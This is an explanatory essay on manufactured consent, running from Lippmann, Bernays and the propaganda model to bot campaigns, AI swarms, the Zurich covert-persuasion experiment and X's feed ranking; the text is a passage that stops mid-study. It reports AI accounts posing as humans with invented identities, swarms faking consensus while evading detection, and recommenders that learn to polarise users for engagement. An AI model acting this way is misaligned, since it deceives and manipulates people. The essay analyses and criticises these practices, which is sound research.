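# Manufactured consent and covert algorithmic influence: how hidden steering works and whether it undermines autonomy

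## What "manufactured consent" means

Manufactured consent is agreement produced by the people who benefit from it, through control over what others see, want or have to choose from. The American journalist Walter Lippmann popularized the idea in 1922, in a book about newspapers, wartime censorship and political leaders. Writers now also apply it to social media feeds, pop-ups that ask to track visitors, targeted advertising and chatbots. In each case, critics make much the same complaint, that someone else arranged for people to agree or to act as if they had.

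How serious a complaint that is depends on what a yes is for.

### What consent does, and when it counts

Consent changes what other people may do. *When User Consent Fails* (Grover, 2025) calls this power "moral magic," a phrase taken from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd. Consent separates a dinner guest from a trespasser, borrowing a car from stealing it, and a handshake from battery. Democratic governments also cite the consent of the governed as a basis for their authority, and a signature binds the parties to a contract. Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, and it must be freely given, informed, specific and unambiguous.

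Philosophers usually say that consent has this power only if it meets four conditions: information, understanding, voluntariness and competence. Understanding is separate from information because a doctor can disclose a risk in obscure Latin without the patient understanding it. Voluntariness rules out threats. Competence is the ability to make the decision at all, which a small child or an unconscious patient lacks. The list comes mostly from medicine, and the philosopher Nir Eyal, who surveys that field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, describes how hard it is to ensure understanding. Many participants in drug trials are told the facts in plain language and still don't understand that they may get a placebo.

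Hidden steering fits awkwardly into this list, which guards mainly against ignorance and force. Someone nudged towards a button by a screen layout may have all the information, understand it and face no threat. Eyal's discussion of voluntariness covers coercion, offers so tempting that they cloud judgement, and situations with no decent alternative. The entry treats manipulation elsewhere, as an open question. If a doctor puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to make the whole feel more hopeful, how far does that undermine the patient's consent? Much of the dispute about algorithms is over the same question, with a ranking system in place of the doctor.

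The standards also vary by domain. A patient can withdraw consent to surgery at any time, but a person who has sold a car or cast a vote cannot take it back. Most sellers have no legal duty to tell a buyer everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood. Political philosophers in the tradition of John Locke have held that citizens can consent to a government tacitly, without explicitly agreeing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes would not be enough for most medical studies. So an agreement that falls short of the medical standard may still be good enough for an election or a purchase.

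### Where the phrase came from

Lippmann begins *Public Opinion* with an island where English, French and German residents stayed friends for six weeks after their countries went to war in 1914, because no ship had brought the news. He argued that people act on a picture of the world, which he called a pseudo-environment, and rely on others to supply the parts they have not experienced themselves. He cited the First World War, when France never published its casualty lists, and Britain, America and Germany spread reports of a big battle's losses over long periods so that readers could not form an impression of the total.

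Walter Lippmann thought a mass public could do little more than say yes or no to a choice that a few people had framed. In one of his examples, Smith opposes the League of Nations, Jones objects to a single article of its covenant, and Brown dislikes everything President Wilson has done. All three vote Republican, and the result looks like a common will. Leaders unite such voters by choosing a symbol, a phrase or emblem vague enough for each voter to attach his own feelings to it.

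Lippmann wrote that the manufacture of consent is "capable of great refinements". He called it an old art that democracy was supposed to have ended, but which had improved because its practitioners now had psychological research and modern communications instead of rules of thumb. He added that nobody had begun to understand the consequences.

Lippmann's account is only partly a protest. He called the symbol an instrument by which a few can exploit many. But he also thought that manipulating masses through symbols was sometimes "the only quick way of having a critical thing done", and that in an uncertain and dangerous environment leaders usually had to secure unity "without real consent". He observed that even wise leaders who consult their followers do so partly "to make them feel that they have freely willed the result".

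Later readers took these passages as a programme for rule by experts. Schudson (2008), in *The "Lippmann-Dewey Debate" and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, argues that this is a misreading. The experts Lippmann wanted were people like the staff of the Census Bureau, who would give elected officials an accurate account of the world but would neither make the decisions nor mould public opinion. Lippmann also did not think ordinary voters were stupid. He thought everyone, including experts, was an outsider to most public questions. Schudson grants that Lippmann trusted experts too much. But Lippmann's belief that some management of opinion was unavoidable does not mean he recommended more of it.

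Edward Bernays, one of the founders of public relations as a profession, recommended more of the manufacture of consent, and sold it. In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) called the intelligent manipulation of mass habits and opinions "an important element in democratic society". In another passage, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Edward Bernays*, he asked whether those who understood the group mind could control the masses "without their knowing about it", and answered that recent practice had proved they could, within limits. Bernays was therefore linking managed agreement to concealment soon after the phrase appeared.

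Two decades later, in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Bernays gave the work a more respectable name. He defined it as taking an engineer's approach to winning public support for an idea or a programme, based on close study of the situation and methods that science or experience had shown to work. The essay is largely a manual. The engineer of consent counts his money, staff and time, learns the subject and sets a goal. He then studies what people know, whom they listen to and what motivates them, and uses that research to choose his themes. He works through the leaders of clubs, unions and churches, and above all he creates news by staging events that will reach far more people than attend them.

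Bernays defended all this as "the very essence of the democratic process", because the freedom to persuade is part of free speech and rival groups can use it against one another. He also argued that it was necessary, because the average American adult had six years of schooling and a leader facing a crisis often could not wait for the public to reach even a general understanding. But he said leaders should educate the public as far as they could, and a public relations adviser should refuse causes he thought antisocial. He admitted that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully.

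Those conditions did little to constrain Bernays himself. Guatemala's elected government had compulsorily purchased land from the United Fruit Company, and Bernays, working for the company, persuaded American newspapers to present President Árbenz as a serious communist threat. The University of Sheffield's history magazine New Histories reports that some think the campaign contributed to the CIA-backed coup that overthrew Árbenz in 1954. Newspaper readers at the time could not easily tell that a fruit company's publicist was behind the story.

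Herman and Chomsky (1988) used the phrase in the title of *Manufacturing Consent*, their account of how the American mass media come to serve powerful interests. Since then, critics have mostly used it as an accusation. According to Chomsky, on chomsky.info, Lippmann recognised the achievements of wartime propaganda and argued that the new art could be used to manufacture consent. This is fair to one side of Lippmann's thinking but leaves out his worry about what the few could do with the technique.

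### Three things people now mean by it

The oldest sense is public acceptance of a policy or an institution. Suppose a town comes to favour a new stadium after a year of local news stories that the developer's press office drafted. The residents never explicitly agreed to the stadium, but their support lets the council approve the funding without trouble.

Other writers use this vocabulary for an individual's click on "I agree". For example, a person visiting a recipe site on a phone may accept cookies (small files that many sites use to track visitors) because the accept button is large and coloured and the alternative is two menus down. Martell (2026), in *Consenting to the Algorithm*, calls consent to social media privacy policies a legal fiction "manufactured through deliberate opacity". Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied cookie banners and found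 that putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices towards whatever was easier to reach. But they also found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banner was not manipulative. Many people who press the coloured button would have agreed anyway, and a count of clicks doesn't identify them.

The phrase also covers a false appearance that other people agree, which is more exactly called manufactured consensus. For example, a diner picks a restaurant because it has three hundred glowing reviews, most of which the owner bought. The diner has consented only to a meal. The reviews work because people tend to follow what others seem to have decided (the bandwagon effect). They also rely on falsehood, while the stadium stories and the cookie banner may contain none.

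These can lead to one another, as when fake accounts make a policy look popular and real people then come to accept it, but each requires different evidence. A click has a date, two identifiable parties and, in Europe, a legal test of validity. Proving that reviews are fake doesn't require showing that anyone believed them. Public acceptance of a policy has many causes, so anyone who calls it manufactured has to show that people would have thought otherwise without the manufacturing, which is much the hardest of these to prove.

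### The argument about algorithms

Applying the concept to software requires a few definitions. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the next video or the first post in a feed, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Autonomy is the capacity to govern one's life by one's own decisions and reasons, though theories differ on what makes a reason one's own. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines covert influence as influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. By this definition, an advertisement that a shopper failed to think about is not covert if a moment's thought would have revealed its influence.

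The argument then runs in five steps.

1. A system changes what people think or choose.
2. Those people do not see this happening and could not readily find it out.
3. Hidden steering of this kind is manipulation.
4. Manipulation takes away autonomy.
5. The agreement that results therefore lacks authority, and does not permit what real consent would permit.

Susser and colleagues hold that information technology suits hidden influence unusually well because it records people's weaknesses, adjusts what each person sees in real time, and goes unnoticed once people are used to it. They extend this concern to politics, since democratic institutions are meant to register decisions that citizens have made for themselves. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, is the most blunt about consent, holding that a user, however well informed, has not consented if the decision was never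 truly theirs. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) extends the worry to whole electorates, arguing that if AI systems can steer decisions on a very large scale, the informed consent that democratic government assumes comes into question.

All five steps have to hold for the same system and the same decision, and each can fail separately. If a feed has a large effect that everybody knows about, and a hidden adjustment affects nobody, the two together are not a case of manufactured consent.

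Whether a system changes anything has to be measured. In 2016 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to build advertisements around voters' personality traits. The claim did much to alarm the public, but a firm's description of its own product is poor evidence that the product changed any votes.

Influence may also be real but quite visible. When Uber drivers try to leave the app, it shows them how close they are to an earnings goal. This may well keep some of them driving, but Susser and colleagues concede that many people who encounter such tactics probably understand them.

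Calling hidden influence "manipulation" raises a different problem. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and as exploiting a weakness in the target's decision-making, but a recommender system that maximises viewing time might lead people towards opinions that nobody at the company chose or even noticed. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same problem for systems that produce text and images, which can influence people during an interaction without any identifiable human intention behind it. Such cases count as manipulation only under a looser definition. Some philosophers also deny that manipulation has to be hidden.

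The popular version of the argument goes furthest beyond its source when it infers from manipulation that people have lost their autonomy. Susser and colleagues write that manipulation always harms autonomy, that it may come in degrees, and that a large enough benefit can justify it. One of their examples, which they find plausibly manipulative, is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. It is hard to believe that a diner who takes the salad for that reason no longer governs her own life.

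The remaining question is whether such consent has authority. Some laws already treat a subverted choice as invalid. Trzaskowski (2024), in *Manipulation by design*, points to privacy statutes in California and Colorado under which agreement does not count as consent if it was obtained through a dark pattern, an interface that substantially subverts or impairs the user's choice. Outside such laws, it is less certain that a subverted choice is invalid. Some of the philosophers Eyal discusses hold that consent is valid if the person had a fair opportunity to choose well, even if the choice they made was not very autonomous. Most people also accept public health campaigns that nudge them without explaining how. Even when consent is invalid, the act it was meant to permit may have another justification. Under the GDPR, a company that cannot rely on a user's click may still be able to process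 the data on one of the other five legal grounds.

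## From press filters to platforms and fake majorities

American newspapers and broadcasters compete with one another and are not censored, yet they often cover foreign affairs in much the same way. Herman and Chomsky explained this with their propaganda model, in which news passes through five filters before it reaches the public: media ownership, advertising, reliance on official sources, organised complaint and anticommunism. Each filter makes some stories cheaper or safer to run than others, so editors make similar choices even though nobody has told them what to print.

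### How the filters work

Ownership matters because reaching a large audience is expensive. In 1837, starting a national weekly in Britain cost less than a thousand pounds. The Sunday Express, which began in 1918, spent over two million pounds before it broke even. British governments had tried to suppress the radical working-class press with prosecutions and special taxes, without much success, but rising costs did suppress it. After Parliament repealed the taxes in the 1850s and 1860s, new local dailies appeared, but none of them was a working-class paper. By the 1980s about two dozen large companies led the American media, and their owners were mostly very wealthy people with a stake in the existing order.

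Advertising also worked against the same papers. The Daily Herald, a left-wing British paper, had 4.7 million readers in its last year, almost twice as many as The Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian combined. But most of those readers were working class and had little to spend. The Herald sold 8.1 per cent of the country's daily papers but received 3.5 per cent of the advertising revenue, and it closed in the 1960s.

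Reporters also need a steady supply of news and cannot be everywhere, so they wait where news regularly breaks, such as the White House, the Pentagon or the police station. Officials seem credible, so reporters can avoid the expense of checking their claims. Officials also produce a lot of material. Around 1980 the US Air Force held 3,200 news conferences in a year, while two large religious organisations that regularly challenged the Pentagon held 34 between them.

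Herman and Chomsky called organised complaint "flak". It includes angry letters, lawsuits, speeches in Congress and threats to withdraw advertising. Complaining on a scale that worries a television network takes money. Accuracy in Media, a group that attacked the press from the right, had an income of $5,000 in 1971 and $1.5 million by the early 1980s, mainly from large corporations and wealthy heirs. The last filter, anticommunism, gave the complainers a charge vague enough to use against almost anyone on the left.

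Herman and Chomsky's best illustration compares American coverage of two crackdowns on trade unions. An editor who wanted to cover the one in Turkey, where the US government supported the military regime, had to pay to find sources and could expect complaints from officials and business groups. For the one in communist Poland, the US government supplied the information and nobody powerful objected. They call the Polish unionists "worthy" victims and the Turkish ones "unworthy", and the result was much the same "as if a commissar had instructed the media". The journalists could be sincere. *The Propaganda Model*, Herman's later defence (2000), describes the system as a decentralised market that needs no conspiracy, though governments and companies do sometimes coordinate a campaign.

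### What the critics say

The evidence in *Manufacturing Consent* concerns news coverage, not whether that coverage won the public's consent. The communications scholar Daniel Hallin and the historian Walter LaFeber pointed out that many Americans kept opposing President Reagan's policy in Central America whatever the press printed. Herman replied that he and Chomsky had offered a model of how the media behave, "not of media effects". He observed that Pravda served the Soviet state even though many citizens disbelieved it.

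That is a fair defence of the model, but if the public often refuses to go along, as Herman said it did over Vietnam and the North American Free Trade Agreement, the filters alone do not show that anyone's consent was manufactured. Herman thought the system's real power was to unite the elite, give "the appearance of democratic consent" and leave the public confused or apathetic enough for elite programmes to go ahead. But confusion and apathy are also effects on audiences, which a researcher cannot establish by counting articles.

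Critics also complain that the model treats audiences as passive, and some of its users do. *Consensus without Consent* (Tan, 2022), for example, extends the model to social media, takes it to predict persuasive effects, and describes the media as injecting messages into the audience. Herman and Chomsky themselves, however, listed public scepticism, alternative media and grassroots sources as limits on propaganda. *The Legacy of Edward Herman* (Mills, 2018), a friendly assessment, still faults the original book for making media systems look too closed and uniform, though it notes that Herman and Chomsky had since addressed some of the book's weaknesses.

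It is also hard to say what would prove the model wrong. Philip Schlesinger, a sympathetic media scholar, objected that Herman and Chomsky never explained how much weight each filter carries. They also expect more open debate when elites disagree. Unless someone measures that disagreement separately, it can be inferred from the coverage itself, so both lively and dull coverage can fit the model. Herman conceded that the model was a first approximation and might not apply in some cases. When coverage of Central America was even more deferential than he had expected from the model, he took this as a sign of the model's strength.

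The propaganda model's defenders have a better answer in paired comparisons, such as the one between Poland and Turkey. A researcher picks two similar events, predicts from American interests which will get more favorable coverage, and then checks the prediction by counting. Herman cites the 1984 elections in Nicaragua and El Salvador, where he says reporters' questions differed exactly in line with the US government's position. Even-handed coverage would have counted against the model. Klaehn, Broudy and colleagues (2018), in *Media Theory, Public Relevance and the Propaganda Model Today*, call it one of the most widely tested models in the social sciences.

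Such comparisons test whether the pattern exists, not what causes it. A newspaper might neglect Turkish prisoners because its editor feared advertisers or because its reporters trusted the State Department, and the article count would be the same. Hallin thought that journalists' professional standards explained much of what they did. Herman answered that those standards lead reporters to official sources, and that asking journalists about their motives was pointless because intent cannot be measured. In *The Propaganda Model and Black Boxes?* (Klaehn, Godler and colleagues, 2018), the model's leading proponents debate with one another whether researchers need to observe the filters in operation. Such observation is probably necessary to learn which filter to fix.

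### The filters on platforms

In *Propaganda 2.0*, Fuchs (2018) checked how well each filter described Google, Facebook and Twitter. The ownership filter applies easily. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg controlled 60.1 per cent of the votes at Facebook, and Google handled 71 per cent of the world's searches. Anyone could now publish for free, but very few people could start a rival to either company. Unlike press barons, the owners also controlled secret algorithms that determined which news much of the population saw first.

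The advertising filter has changed more. Between 2010 and 2015 the internet's share of the world's advertising spending rose from 17.9 to 28.3 per cent while newspapers' share fell from 20.5 to 14.8 per cent, so platforms depend on advertisers and have taken money from newsrooms. The Herald suffered because advertisers did not want its readers, whereas a platform sells access to particular users whatever they are reading, so an advertiser has less opportunity to deprive a publication it dislikes of revenue. Fuchs is more worried that paid posts look like ordinary ones. He also suspects that companies overrate targeted advertising, since users click on about one advertisement in a thousand.

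Official sources no longer control what gets published, but big organisations still get most of the attention. In November 2016, CNN's website was the 72nd most visited in the world, while that of the independent news programme Democracy Now! ranked 9,493rd. Coca-Cola had almost 100 million Facebook fans, while Bernie Sanders, who had just run for president, had under 5 million. Attention could also be bought, and Fuchs gives the example of a company that sold Facebook followers in batches.

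The concept of flak applies poorly to platforms. Fuchs redefines it as lobbying aimed directly at users, and includes politicians' accounts, hate speech and automated posts. Flak originally worked by making an editor nervous about the next story. A politician can post to his own followers without involving an editor, and if that counts as flak, so does most campaigning. A government threatening a platform's managers with regulation would be a closer parallel.

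Fuchs broadens anticommunism into "dominant ideologies", a change Herman had begun by suggesting that faith in markets had replaced anticommunism. Fuchs offers some evidence that the press and platforms work together. He cites a study of 812 British news stories about Jeremy Corbyn, the left-wing Labour leader, in which 89 per cent left out, distorted or challenged his views. That figure overstates the bias, because challenging a politician's views is part of a reporter's job. Another study found Twitter users repeating phrases such as "loony left" and linking to the articles they came from. Other users replied with satire and counterarguments, which most newspaper readers could not do in 1988.

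So the model describes the companies fairly well, but it explains much less about what they show people. Herman and Chomsky could count articles because everyone who bought the New York Times on a given day got the same stories. Two Facebook users get different feeds, so a researcher who wants to compare coverage of Poland and Turkey has to find out what each user saw. Much of the material also comes from other users, who may spread a slogan without owning a media company or answering to anyone.

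Most importantly, no editor chooses each item. The old filters worked through human judgement, as when an editor expected trouble and dropped a story. Nobody can intimidate a recommender system in that way. According to Fuchs, Facebook's system took account of how often a user interacted with the person posting, the type of post and its existing popularity. People at the company choose those signals, but outsiders who can fake them can get a post promoted without convincing an editor that it is news.

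### Woolley's sixth filter

Samuel Woolley, who studies online propaganda, built his book *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023) around this weakness. He spent more than eight years interviewing and observing the people who make and hire fake accounts, according to a review by Park (2026), *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*. Woolley proposes adding the automated and anonymous manipulation of social media to the original five filters as a sixth. This manipulation produces the manufactured consensus of his title.

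Suppose a consultancy wants a planned road toll to look hated. It sets up bots, which post automatically, and sockpuppets, which are false identities run by people. These accounts all attack the toll and like one another's posts. To get past the platform's bot detection, the consultancy may also use a "phone farm", a large set of real phones whose activity looks like that of ordinary users.

The platform's ranking system detects a burst of activity but not that one client paid for it. The hashtag reaches the trending list, and the system starts showing it to real drivers who had no part in the campaign. A local reporter sees the list and writes about a "public backlash". Some drivers who had no strong view then see the same opinion in their feeds and in the paper, and go along with what looks like the majority. Their posts against the toll are genuine, which makes the original campaign harder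 to find. Woolley compares the cycle to an ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail.

"Filter" is an odd word for fake accounts, since they add material and the other five filters mostly keep it out. But adding enough material can also bury a story. Herman and Chomsky mention that American propagandists in the First World War found that one of the best ways to control the news was to swamp it with official facts. Individuals can now do this too. Woolley met Carlos Merlo, known as the "King of Mexican Fake News", and a man he calls Hernan, who rents the profiles of rising influencers to political campaigns.

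Researchers have good evidence that the fake accounts exist. Fuchs cites an analysis by Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley of about ten million tweets from around the third presidential debate of 2016, which found that bots posted 36.1 per cent of the pro-Trump tweets and 23.5 per cent of the pro-Clinton ones. These percentages don't measure how many people read the tweets, and Park notes that Woolley's reluctance to count makes it hard to compare such campaigns with real political movements.

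The evidence is weakest on whether real people adjust their views. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed operation that posed as American users on Twitter in 2016, is probably the most famous case. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Woolley argues that propagandists often want apathy or general discontent more than votes. That may be true, but Herman gave much the same answer, and it is no easier to test here.

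### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) give the Russian figures in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, but they expect the next operations to be more dangerous. They argue that human operators were too slow and expensive to do better. They define an AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

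Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, such as by posting the same text at the same moment. A swarm could give each account its own slang, photographs and posting habits. It could also plant one idea in several communities that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support across political divides. The authors call the result "synthetic consensus".

They explain its pull by readers' assumption that the judgements are independent. When a hundred people have each looked into a question and agree, their agreement is good evidence, but if one operator wrote all hundred opinions, they show only what one person wants people to think. A reader who cannot tell the difference will give the apparent majority far too much weight. That reader need not be foolish or conformist, since it is usually sensible to pay attention when many strangers reach the same conclusion.

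The article gives a warning and a set of proposals, but it does not measure the effects of any swarm. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. They do point to some existing practices, such as a pro-Kremlin network of websites that has few human visitors and seems to have been built so that AI developers would collect its articles as training data.

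Schroeder and colleagues mainly propose requiring platforms to watch continuously for unusual coordination and to let outsiders audit the results. Regulators would then assess whether accounts are independent without having to decide which opinions are true. They also want labels that users can switch on for suspicious posts, a network of research groups to publish incident reports, and rules that stop anyone earning money from swarm content. They acknowledge that a real grassroots campaign can also produce a sudden burst of similar posts, and that making everyone prove they are human could expose dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

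### The Zurich experiment

By then, researchers at the University of Zurich had tested undisclosed AI accounts on real people in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", which gives researchers a public record of persuasion.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the procedure. A program assigned each post at random to one of three methods. In the generic method, AI models saw only the post. In the personalised method, they also received another model's guesses at the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's last hundred posts and comments. The third method used a model the team had trained on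 comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the system wrote sixteen replies, ran a knockout tournament between them with an AI judge, and posted the winner after a random delay, typically about a quarter of an hour. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those in the forum's own style 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human commenters. Guessing the author's background made no clear difference, since personalised and generic replies did almost equally well. The team also reports that no forum user raised a suspicion that its accounts were using AI.

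The comparison with humans is the weakest part. Only the AI methods were randomly assigned, and the human figure comes from ordinary users' comments, no doubt including many hasty one-line replies. The team also dropped posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061. If losing an argument makes people more or less likely to delete a post, the percentages are biased. The Decoder, a news site, reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, about 8 per cent, though that count probably includes follow-up replies. A delta also records only what someone was willing to concede in public that day, on a forum where conceding is considered polite.

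Later work supports the finding that AI can argue better than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that randomly assigned participants to talk to a human or an AI, and the AI was more persuasive than the experts. But people on r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments, which few users of other services do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. The chatbot shifted those views by the equivalent of one percentage point.

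The Zurich researchers placed individual persuaders in a conversation and never tried to make an opinion look popular, so their experiment doesn't test a fake majority either. But it shows that AI accounts can take part in a busy forum for four months without being exposed, which both Woolley's sixth filter and the swarm scenario require.

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people might stop taking part in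 the forum if they suspected they were talking to bots.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised, but argued that the question was important and that telling people would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

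Everyone who posted on the forum had invited strangers to change their mind, which is the researchers' best defence, but the invitation was made under rules that excluded AI, and posters had no reason to expect made-up testimony. An argument about policing can be sound whoever wrote it, but a claim of personal experience is evidence only if the speaker had that experience, so a reader persuaded by a false claim has been deceived about the evidence. The moderators also said that they regularly help researchers who ask first, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its members.

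Researchers can hide whether people are talking to an AI without hiding the study itself. The participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but they had all given informed consent to take part. The Zurich team wanted a natural setting because people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, and it got one by giving the people it studied no chance to refuse.

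## How ranking steers what people see and think

Fake accounts succeed by sending false signals to a ranking system. That system also orders genuine posts, so it can influence people even when nobody is faking anything. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to examine because it has published much of the code for "For You", its algorithmic feed.

### How a feed comes together

X builds a new feed each time a user requests one, and describes most of the process in the notes that accompany its code (X, 2026).

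1. The system gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, it converts the user's history and each available post into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
3. A neural network predicts how likely this user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying, watching the video, blocking the author or reporting it.
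4. The system combines the predictions into a single score for each post.
5. It sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones, with some adjustments for variety.
6. It records what the user does. Those responses join the history behind the next feed, and engineers can train later versions of the network on them.

X says its engineers have removed "every single hand-engineered feature", so nobody writes a rule that ranks cats above politics. The network picks up from past behaviour which posts get which responses. People at the company still decide which responses count and by how much, and they do so in the fourth step:

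score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight. X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for a report. The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. X added a note to clarify this after some readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so a small weight on reports would hardly ever affect the order.

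Suppose three posts could appear at the top of one user's feed. The probabilities below are invented, but the first column of scores uses X's weights.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| Jibe at a politician | 5% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.342 | 0.102 |
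| Guide to mending a bicycle | 10% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.235 | 0.215 |

The jibe initially scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 + 20 × 0.002 − 234 × 0.0001, or 0.342, mostly from expected replies. It tops the feed even though this user is four times as likely to like the photo. If an engineer cuts the reply weight from 5 to 1, the jibe drops from first place to last, even though the posts, the user and the predictions haven't changed.

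X also multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account, and lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. A jibe from an account the user doesn't follow would score 0.256 and still rank first.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms often adjust their ranking weights. A study of the algorithm's effects therefore measures only one version of it. When Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* In August 2026, a reply was worth ten likes. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the public code, reports that by December 2026 the weight for a like on X had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72.

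A high reply weight also rewards posts that people reply to in anger. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about values such as humility and hedonism, then compared their answers with the posts in their two feeds. X was more likely to amplify posts into For You if they conflicted with the user's values than if they fitted them. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with weights, because any feed that adds strangers' posts would probably match a user's values less well than one the user had assembled. But the researchers also found that people engaged more with content they disagreed with, and a system that counts replies will treat that engagement as interest. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reports that X served more of this material to Democrats, for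 reasons that remain unclear.

### Serving preferences or shifting them

Users' tastes change over months, although the table treats them as fixed. A system that maximises engagement can therefore succeed either by finding what people already like or by changing them so that they are easier to keep engaged.

Suppose a user clicks on half of the cooking videos she is shown, no matter how many she has seen. She clicks on only 30 per cent of angry political videos at first, but each one she sees raises that figure by ten percentage points, up to 90 per cent. A system that maximises clicks on the next visit alone will always show her cooking, which yields an average of five clicks over ten visits. A system that maximises total clicks over the ten visits will show her politics from the start, which yields an average of 6.9. It gets fewer clicks on the first two visits but more later, because it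 has changed her tastes. It can do this without anyone programming it to make her angrier, since showing her politics produces more clicks overall.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender on a simulated media platform using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to increase its total reward over time. The recommender consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early suggestions, because later suggestions that suited their new views then succeeded more reliably.

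In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers use records of past behaviour to predict how a recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it, and penalise it for changes outside a range they considered safe. One candidate for the safe range is how preferences would have drifted without the system. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative strategies and still attracted engagement. Choosing the range is hard because tastes change constantly, some people want theirs to change, and designers cannot use simulations to settle the question of autonomy, which is whether an altered taste is still one's own.

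These results show that the incentive exists if users respond as the programmers assumed, but not that any real platform acts on it. X's published formula scores a post by the responses it is likely to get from the viewer now, so it is closer to the one-step system that kept showing cooking. But a company that tests two versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with more use is selecting for long-run engagement, even if each version ranks posts only by predicted immediate responses. Similarly, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that an outer process that selects among short-sighted learners can produce learners that change their users.

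There is less evidence from real platforms, and some of it points the other way. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had bots copy real people's YouTube histories and then follow only the site's recommendations. On average, this led to less partisan viewing than the real users' own choices. The study tested what YouTube recommends, but bots have no preferences to shift, so it couldn't show how years of recommendations affect a person.

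### Seven weeks on X

A feed's effect on opinion has to be measured in people, and the best test so far is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between For You and a chronological feed called Following, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's cooperation. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned them to one of the feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

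About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the study contains two experiments. One turned the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and the other turned it off for people who had.

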